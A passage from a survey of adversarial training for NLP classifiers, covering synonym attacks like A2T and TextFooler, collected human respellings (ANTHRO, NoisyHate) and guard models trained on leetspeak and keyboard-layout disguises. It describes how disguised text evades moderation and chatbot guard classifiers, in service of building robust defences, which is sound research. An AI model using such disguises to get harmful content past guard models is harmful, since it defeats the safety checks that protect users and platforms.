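The hybrid defence in the title uses a small network to send each input to one of three defences, two of which can refuse to answer. It doesn't vary the training edits. Abouzaid and colleagues report 89.4% accuracy on attacked FEVER texts, but only for the 19% that the system answered. It classified about 17% of all attacked texts correctly, compared with 67.3% for FreeLB, which always answers. Refusing to answer is a good response to a deliberate attack, but it doesn't help a user who has made a typing mistake.

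### Cheaper synonym searches

Generating adversarial text during training was slow enough in 2021 to discourage its use. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduced a faster attack, A2T, which Xu and colleagues later used for comparison. TextFooler finds the important words by deleting each word in turn and rerunning the classifier. A2T instead ranks all the words by the gradient of the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It then replaces words with synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, in order of importance, and uses a smaller network than TextFooler to check that the meaning has stayed similar. In the paper's timing test, A2T took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268.

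A2T creates new adversarial texts before each pass through the data, so the edits adapt as the classifier changes. It needs to edit only a fraction of the training texts, and editing more did not reliably make the classifier more robust. A second version, A2T-MLM, takes its replacement words from BERT.

The study compares both versions with SSMBA, which masks and rebuilds text, and with back-translation, adding roughly the same number of examples for each. The table shows how often fresh attacks succeeded against BERT classifiers on film reviews and on SNLI, an inference test like MNLI.

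| Added to training | Film reviews, A2T attack | Film reviews, A2T-MLM attack | SNLI, A2T attack | SNLI, A2T-MLM attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.9% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| A2T | 12.7% | 61.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| A2T-MLM | 34.5% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 37.1% |
| SSMBA | 29.5% | 59.6% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
| Back-translation | 33.1% | 68.8% | 48.3% | 77.3% |

Each adversarial training method was by far the best against the attack used in its training, but its advantage over SSMBA mostly disappeared against the other attack. On film reviews, SSMBA defended better against A2T than A2T-MLM training did, and slightly better against A2T-MLM than A2T training did, even though SSMBA generates its edits without using the classifier. Searching for edits that fool the classifier therefore gave little extra protection against an attack that chooses synonyms differently.

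The A2T attacks change at most 10% of the words, and attacks with looser limits still worked well after training. TextFooler attacks generated separately for each classifier succeeded against 85.0% of film reviews with the ordinary classifier and 66.0% with the A2T-trained one. On Yelp reviews, A2T training slightly raised TextFooler's success rate, from 55.9% to 57.9%. Transferred attacks would have made the A2T-trained classifier look much more robust, since it correctly classified 94.0% of the film reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool the ordinary classifier.

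The source of the replacement words affected clean accuracy. On SNLI, A2T training changed BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 90.2%, while A2T-MLM training lowered it to 87.9%. The paper attributes the larger drop to wrong labels, a known risk when a masked language model picks the words. It suggests that wrong labels also explain why RoBERTa classifiers were usually more vulnerable than BERT classifiers to A2T-MLM attacks. RoBERTa is generally the better classifier, so when an edit changes the correct label, it may be more likely to predict the new label, which the test counts as an error.

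### Dropout and cropping

Random methods can also improve a model's general accuracy, whether or not they make it harder to attack. EDA raised the accuracy of small networks, especially with little training data, but it slightly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy in tests by Ng and colleagues.

Ordinary dropout became a popular augmentation for training text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. SimCSE leaves the words unchanged and passes the text through the network twice, with different units switched off each time. A contrastive loss like CDAE's then pulls the two resulting vectors together. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training of text embeddings* (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025) compares this with cropping, where the vectors come from two different two-sentence pieces of the same text.

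González-Márquez and colleagues compared dropout and cropping by training MPNet, a model the size of BERT, for one pass over 24,347 abstracts of machine-learning papers. They used the same loss and similar text lengths for both methods. Averaged across five types of task, the embeddings scored 38.9% before this training, 46.9% after training with dropout and 51.8% after training with cropping. Cropping was better on 16 of 19 tasks, and results were similar with BERT and RoBERTa.

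Classification improved the least, from an average of 61.6% over seven tasks before training to 63.3% after dropout and 64.2% after cropping. Dropout beat cropping on three tasks, all of which involved classifying sentiment, in Amazon reviews, film reviews and tweets. Two pieces of the same text usually share a subject but not always an opinion, so cropping may make the model less sensitive to sentiment. For example, a restaurant review may praise the food in one sentence and complain about the service in another.

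In this comparison, cropping the input did better overall than random noise inside the network, even though cropping is a cruder change. However, cropping isn't a learned perturbation, and the tests contain no edited text, since they measure how useful the embeddings are in general.

### Edit rate and computation

A fair test of learned edits would give each method the same number of edits per text, the same number of edited texts and the same computing time. None of these studies keeps all three equal for learned and random edits.

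| Comparison | Size of the change | Amount of training data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary and gradient-guided edits (Tamber and colleagues) | matched, one step each | matched | not matched; the gradient method needs extra gradient calculations |
| Feature-space changes and paraphrases (Liu and colleagues) | not comparable | same originals, passes and α | not matched; paraphrasing costs more |
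| A2T and A2T-MLM | same limit, 10% of words | about equal | not matched |
| A2T and SSMBA | not matched | about equal | not matched |
| Dropout and cropping (González-Márquez and colleagues) | not comparable | matched | about equal, two readings per text |

Tamber and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of random and targeted edits, but they chose the weight w separately for each method, based on clean loss. For the retriever at middle strength, w was 65,536 for rudimentary edits and 512 for gradient-guided swaps. The weaker result for gradient-guided swaps may therefore partly reflect a weight that was too low for robustness. They report training times only for the combined method, which took about 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor for the retriever and 40 hours on four for the reranker.

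Giving each method equal computing time could change the results substantially. During training, A2T may query the classifier up to 200 times for each text it attacks. A full training step takes roughly as long as three queries, so 200 queries take as long as training on about 66 randomly edited copies. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* doesn't test this alternative, or random replacement from A2T's own synonym lists.

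### Predicting which perturbations training can fix

Trying every perturbation in training is expensive, so a developer would benefit from knowing in advance which ones are worth including. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, propose a measure called learnability, which is how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation. They estimate it in three steps:

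1. They give every text a random label, 0 or 1, so that the original content can't help to predict the label.
2. They perturb each text labelled 1 with probability p, and leave the texts labelled 0 unchanged. Apart from chance, the perturbation is now the only clue to the label.
3. They train a classifier on these texts and test it on texts labelled 1, once with all of them perturbed and once with none of them perturbed.

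```
learnability = accuracy on perturbed texts − accuracy on the same texts unperturbed
```

If the classifier assigns label 1 to 95% of the perturbed texts but to 10% of the same texts without the perturbation, learnability is 0.85. The labels need to be random. If the program perturbed only negative reviews, the classifier could predict the label from negative words and ignore the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues repeat the procedure with several values of p and report the area under the curve of learnability against log p. The logarithmic scale gives more weight to perturbations that a model can detect from a few examples.

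Eight random perturbations were tested on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet (another pretrained model) and a recurrent network. Averaged over the four models, the summary score on film reviews ranged from 1.36 for added or missing spaces to 2.07 for "leet", which replaces letters with digits, as in "qui3t". Shuffled words scored 1.42, keyboard slips 1.58 and lookalike letters 1.93. The order varied between models. For example, keyboard slips were easier to detect than random capitals for BERT but harder for the recurrent network.

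Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that a model loses more accuracy to a perturbation that it can easily learn to detect, even if the perturbation was absent from training. They also hypothesized that augmentation with such a perturbation brings a larger gain. They report strong evidence for both hypotheses, including a statistically significant inverse correlation between learnability and robustness. These results would make sense if an easily detected perturbation strongly changes the model's internal representation of a text. Training on perturbed copies with their correct labels would then train the model to ignore this change, which carries no information about the label.

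The two findings are less independent than they may seem. If A0 is accuracy on clean text, A1 is accuracy on perturbed text after ordinary training and A2 is accuracy on perturbed text after augmentation, then

```
robustness                =  A1 − A0
gain from augmentation    =  A2 − A1
```

A low A1 lowers the first quantity and raises the second. Suppose clean accuracy is 94% and augmentation always brings perturbed accuracy to 92%. A perturbation that first reduced accuracy to 60% would show a gain of 32 points, and one that reduced it to 91% would show a gain of one point. In this example, learnability would predict the gain simply because it predicts the initial drop in accuracy. A developer could measure that drop without any training by running the existing classifier on perturbed text.

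The learnability measure also suits some edits better than others. Zhang and colleagues require a perturbed text to be distinguishable from an ordinary one, which rules out swapping male and female words, for example. A good masked language model may replace "good" with "fine" and leave nothing for a detector to learn. Learnability would then be low, and the hypotheses would predict that the classifier is already robust to the edit and would gain little from augmentation. CLARE's success against BERT shows that this prediction can fail when a search chooses among fluent edits. Zhang and colleagues tested only edits made without reference to the classifier, so their results apply more to natural noise than to attacks.

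## Human edits, human judgements and moderation classifiers in use

People who want to get an insult past a moderation filter often respell it by hand, as "mor0n" or "stuuupid". Most of the edits in the experiments so far came from programs, so classifiers trained on them may be poorly prepared for what people write. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used their program ANTHRO to collect over 600,000 respellings from 18 million real texts, including tweets, search queries, and comments on Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. They chose sources with a lot of offensive language because these were likely to contain many disguised words.

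### Grouping spellings by sound

The imitation models for speech and typing errors learned from pairs of clean and erroneous text. Comments don't come with a clean version, so ANTHRO has to infer which word each odd spelling stands for. It treats two spellings as the same word if they sound alike and differ by only a few characters.

To compare sounds, it adapts Soundex, a method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' version treats lookalike symbols as the letters they resemble, such as "0" for "o", and adds a setting, k, that keeps the first k + 1 characters in the code. At k = 0, "dirty" and "dart" share the code D630, but at k = 1 their codes are DI630 and DA630.

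The respellings of a word w are then all the collected spellings v that have the same code and are within d character edits:

```
respellings(w) = { v :  code_k(v) = code_k(w)  and  distance(v, w) ≤ d }
```

With k and d both set to 1, as in the paper's attacks, a search for "democrats" finds "demokRATs", but a search for "dirty" misses "dirrrty", which is two insertions away. Raising d finds more real respellings but also more unrelated words. Even with both set to 1, the search returns some unrelated words. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that ANTHRO treats "maim" and "mam" as respellings of each other. By the same rule, "nod" would count as a respelling of "not".

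### Simulated respellings in real comments

Le and colleagues checked how many of the respellings produced by four attack programs appear in real comments. For Reddit, they checked respellings of five offensive words and counted a respelling if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they searched 34 million comments for respellings of over 3,000 offensive words.

| Attack | How it alters words | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
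|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | collected respellings | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | simulated typos | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | accented letters | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | lookalike symbols | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO has an advantage in this test because its collection includes Reddit and news comments. The low figures for the other programs are more informative, especially for TextBugger, whose edits are meant to look like human typos.

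However, the table shows only what share of the simulated respellings are real. For training, the share of real respellings that a program can produce matters at least as much, and Le and colleagues did not measure it. Training on unrealistic edits can still help, as Karpukhin and colleagues found when random character noise made a translation model more robust to human misspellings.

### Human ratings against TextBugger

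Le and colleagues also asked people to compare ANTHRO's edits with TextBugger's. They ran both attacks on 200 comments from a toxicity dataset and kept those where both fooled a BERT classifier. Judges saw each original comment with its two altered versions, and chose which version better preserved the meaning and which was more likely written by a person. They could also say they couldn't decide.

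Crowdworkers scored ANTHRO 0.82 for preserving meaning and 0.71 for looking human-written, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means ANTHRO always won. Professional annotators scored it 0.75 and 0.70. The paper's headline claim that ANTHRO is over 50% better at preserving meaning comes from comparing the meaning scores with 0.5. Each score is based on only about 50 judgements, but all four preferences were statistically significant.

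The judges' reasons explain some of the difference. They preferred "faiilure" to "faioure" because it was easier to read, and "dummb" to "dub" because "dub" is a different word. These are relative judgements, so they don't show how often either program's edits would leave a reader unsure of the correct label.

### Adversarial training on collected respellings

For adversarial training, Le and colleagues collected a separate set of respellings from the 34 million news comments, so the classifier didn't train on the attacker's own list. They used these respellings to attack the training texts, then trained BERT on equal numbers of original and altered texts. The table shows how often ANTHRO's attack succeeded. The sound-based network receives sound codes instead of spellings.

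| Classifier | Toxic comments | Hate speech | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 72% | 82% | 71% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 41% | 30% | 35% |
| Sound-based network | 14% | 2% | 15% |

Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by roughly half or more. Cleaning the input with three programs, including a neural spelling corrector, only lowered it to between 60% and 65%. But adversarial training gave much less protection when the attacker could also use TextBugger's edits. This combined attack succeeded on 72% of toxic comments after the training, compared with 82% before. The sound-based network did even worse, with the combined attack succeeding on 86%, because TextBugger's typos often change how a word sounds.

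The paper then compares the adversarially trained BERT with Google's Perspective service. On 200 toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.95 with no respellings, 0.90 when a quarter of each comment's words had random respellings from ANTHRO's collection, and 0.82 when half did. The trained BERT's score stayed fairly constant, and Le and colleagues report that it outperformed Perspective by 3% to 14%. A search that combined ANTHRO's and TextBugger's edits reduced Perspective's score to 0.12.

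Le and colleagues call these scores precision, but the test contained only toxic comments, so the scores are probably the share of comments that each system flagged. The test therefore can't measure false alarms. The paper's attacks are all meant to make toxic text pass as harmless. If the training data also had respellings only in toxic comments, BERT may have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity, and would then flag a friendly comment such as "sooo gooood".

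The comparison also favours BERT because it had trained on the same kind of edits as those in the test. Le and colleagues did not train a BERT classifier on random character noise, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using real respellings.

### NoisyHate

Ye and colleagues built a test set from collected respellings and had people check it. They started with Jigsaw, a public set of about two million comments with toxicity ratings, and removed comments that contained non-standard English words. The remaining steps were:

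1. A BERT classifier scored each comment with one word removed at a time, to find the word that mattered most to the toxicity rating.
2. The program replaced that word with a respelling from ANTHRO, giving rarer types of respelling a better chance of selection. This produced 2,120 comments.
3. Five crowdworkers per comment had to click on the altered word and then rate, from 1 to 5, how well it could stand in for the original.
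4. Ye and colleagues dropped the cases in which workers had failed to find the altered word, which left 1,707 comments, and then kept the 1,339 with high-quality respellings.

The respellings therefore come from real users, but a program decided where to put them, and nobody posted these comments in this form. Each comment has only one altered word, because a single bad respelling could have led workers to reject the whole comment.

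Ye and colleagues sort the respellings into repeated letters ("stuppppid"), missing letters ("stupd"), special characters ("5tupid"), mixed capitals ("sTuPId") and capitals that spell out a second word ("repubLIEcans"). Workers accepted 88.8% of the last type, but rejected over 30% of those with missing letters or special characters. This suggests that developers still need to check collected respellings before training on them, because a respelling that one person used may not be clear to readers in another sentence.

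As with ANTHRO, every comment in the test set is toxic, so a model's accuracy is the share of comments it flags, and the test can't measure false alarms. With the usual threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the respelled ones. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets did best on the originals, at 91.5%, but no model except Perspective exceeded 55.7% on the respelled comments. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by at least 35 points when one word per comment was respelled.

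Correcting the spelling first would help with some types of alteration more than others. Google's search suggestions restored 75.5% of the altered words overall, but only 32.2% of those with special characters. Pyspellchecker, a simple word-by-word checker, restored 80.9% of the words with special characters, but only 48.0% of those with missing letters.

ANTHRO and NoisyHate cover only changes within a word. They provide no evidence on how often people insert, delete or replace whole words to evade a classifier. Most of the perturbation models in earlier experiments make these whole-word edits.

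### Enforcing meaning and grammar

Human judgements are also available for word substitutions made by attack programs. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Earlier studies had often asked people how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues thought this was too lenient, because two sentences can look similar and still mean different things. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

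"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" had people rate, from 1 to 5, how well edits preserved a text's meaning, and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid edit. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a successful attack because the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also judge the new wording negative. A grammar checker found that 38% of the two attacks' edits introduced errors.

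Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It used the same search but required higher word and sentence similarity and added a grammar check. They set the similarity thresholds at the levels where people agreed that the meaning was intact. The attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, but the remaining successes are more convincing evidence of a weakness. For instance, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT label the sentence positive.

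The low ratings imply that a classifier trained on unfiltered attack output will learn from many texts that no longer have the meaning their labels were based on. Annotators also often couldn't tell the original sentiment of Yelp reviews edited by the trained generator. TextFooler's large drop doesn't mean that most of its edits need a new label, though, because an edit can change the meaning without affecting the label, as CLARE's "cable television" edit did, and a strict filter also rejects some good edits.

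Adding TextFooler's edits to the training data lowered the classifier's accuracy, while adding the stricter attack's edits did not. But strict filtering leaves far fewer adversarial examples to train on. TextFooler succeeded on over 80% of texts, and the stricter attack on under 20%.

Filters also affect how attacks compare. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, but it required a minimum similarity of only 0.5 for replacement words, compared with 0.75 for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often. Attack success rates from different papers therefore don't reliably show which attack produces the most useful training edits.

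A better filter might avoid some of the tradeoff. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) replaces the sentence encoder that measures similarity with one that better recognises antonyms. The new encoder scores 1.2 to 5.1 times as high as other encoders on the paper's own metric for attacks' real success.

### Evasion changes over time

Observing a classifier in use can show which edits matter, but the findings may not last because both the classifier and the evaders can change. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered comments from older papers to Perspective. Respelling "idiot" as "idiiot" had lowered one comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20, but the respelled comment now scored 0.88. The score of a comment containing "mo.ron" had risen from 0.13 to 0.86. Perspective had evidently improved on these examples, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether this came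 from training on edited text, cleaning the input or some other change.

If a platform retrains its classifier on repeated letters and then finds fewer posts that use them, the new classifier may have discouraged evasion, or the same people may have switched to a disguise that the platform doesn't yet recognise. It is hard to tell which from moderation records, because they contain only the evasion that someone noticed. They are good evidence that a kind of edit exists, but weak evidence of how common it is or whether training on it reduced evasion overall.

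### Facebook's engagement-bait classifier

*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, by Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, used real posts in this limited way. They worked on a classifier for "engagement bait", meaning Facebook posts that beg for likes, comments or shares. They listed ten kinds of disguise from earlier papers and public posts, including "P.l.e.a.s.e l.i.k.e", accented letters, random spaces and "/\" for "A".

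The pipeline uses one rule to remove a character repeated between the letters of a word and another to convert lookalike symbols to ordinary letters. The resulting text goes to Continuous Word2Vec (CW2V), which represents each word by how similar its spelling is to several hundred reference words. A small neural network turns these similarities into a vector, so a misspelled word gets nearly the same vector as the original.

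The test used 5,000 labelled posts, with a randomly chosen disguise applied to every word longer than two characters. The results table shows AUC (also called AUROC), where random guessing scores 0.5. FastText here builds a word's vector from character n-grams, which are short sequences of letters.

| Classifier | Original posts | Disguised posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules and CW2V | 0.704 | 0.673 |
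| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| Both rules and BERT | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText, 5,000 original and 5,000 disguised posts | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| Both rules and FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.792 | 0.751 |

The paper emphasises that its full pipeline fell only from 0.70 on the original posts to 0.67 on the disguised ones, while FastText fell from 0.76 to 0.64 (0.63 in the detailed results). But the two rules combined with FastText beat the full pipeline on both kinds of post, and scored higher on disguised posts than the pipeline did on the originals.

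Training on disguised posts raised FastText's score on such posts by 0.014, whereas the rules raised it by 0.116. The smaller gain may understate the benefit of adversarial training. The paper mentions disguised posts only in the training of the word vectors, so the classifier that used those vectors may have trained on clean posts alone. The rules also had an advantage because Bhalerao and colleagues designed them for the disguises in the test. Spaced-out letters and lookalike symbols follow fixed patterns, so a short program can undo them without learning.

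Although the list was based on real posts, this was a laboratory test. Bhalerao and colleagues added the disguises artificially, and their classifier used only text. They expect most production systems to also use images, engagement figures and information about users.

### Guard models and their training edits

Recent moderation classifiers include guard models, which check both the requests people send to a chatbot and its answers. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter guard model from the software company ServiceNow. The developers altered its synthetic training data with character noise, typing errors, leetspeak, word-level paraphrases and changes of word order to make the model less sensitive to superficial variation.

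AprielGuard had an F1 score of 0.93 on public tests of attempts to manipulate a chatbot, compared with 0.88 for the best of the other models. The evaluation has no ablation in which the same model is trained without the altered text, so the results don't show whether the high score comes from that text, the model's size or its other training data. The evaluation also lacks a test set with typos or leetspeak.

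*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports results on altered text for a guard with 0.6 billion parameters that covers Russian and English. In training, the researchers applied eight kinds of disguise to both harmful and harmless texts, so that a disguise alone would not indicate harm. The test on Russian requests also used eight kinds, five of which were in the training data. The table shows the two types of error for this guard and three others.

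| Guard | False alarms, plain | Missed harm, plain | False alarms, disguised | Missed harm, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6 billion | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6 billion | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, 0.6 billion | 3% | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the least harm in both disguised and plain requests. Disguises still raised its rate of missed harm by eight points, about as much as for the small Qwen3Guard, and raised its false alarms by more. The plain set seems to include requests that have no disguised version, so these differences are approximate. Oblakov and colleagues also assembled the test set and used it during development, which favours their model.

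The false alarms were worst for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, which turns the Russian for "hello" into "ghbdtn". HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in this form, although the training data included both harmful and harmless text with the same disguise. The test used fixed disguises and did not include an attacker who adapts to the guard.

Other developers use such edits only for testing. *PL-Guard* (2025) supplies 900 Polish test texts for guard models, along with altered versions with typing errors, scanning errors, changed accents and character swaps.

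### An ablation for hate speech

Developers seldom publish ablations of their training edits, but one academic paper, *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (Mou and Lee, 2024), reports one. Mou and Lee trained a recurrent network on about 59,000 messages from Twitter, a web forum and Wikipedia, with and without added text from six programs. Five of the programs edit existing messages, using methods such as character swaps, synonym replacement and EDA. The sixth uses GPT-2 to write new messages.

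Mou and Lee prevented the editing programs from inserting or deleting "no" and "not", and from changing words on a list of sensitive terms. When they checked 1,200 of the edited texts by hand, only one had a wrong label, and EDA's random deletion had caused it. These programs do not search for edits that fool the classifier, which probably explains why far more labels stayed correct than we would expect from TextFooler's ratings.

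The added text made little difference to robustness. Mou and Lee used the same six programs to alter hate messages from the test set, and compared the network's scores with and without the added training text. Training on text from all six programs improved the scores by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on which program altered the test messages. The score rose from 87.0% to 87.6% for character swaps and from 88.5% to 88.9% for EDA. Most of these gains are about the size of the variation between training runs. On unaltered messages, adding character swaps or EDA edits did not improve accuracy, but adding GPT-2's messages consistently did.
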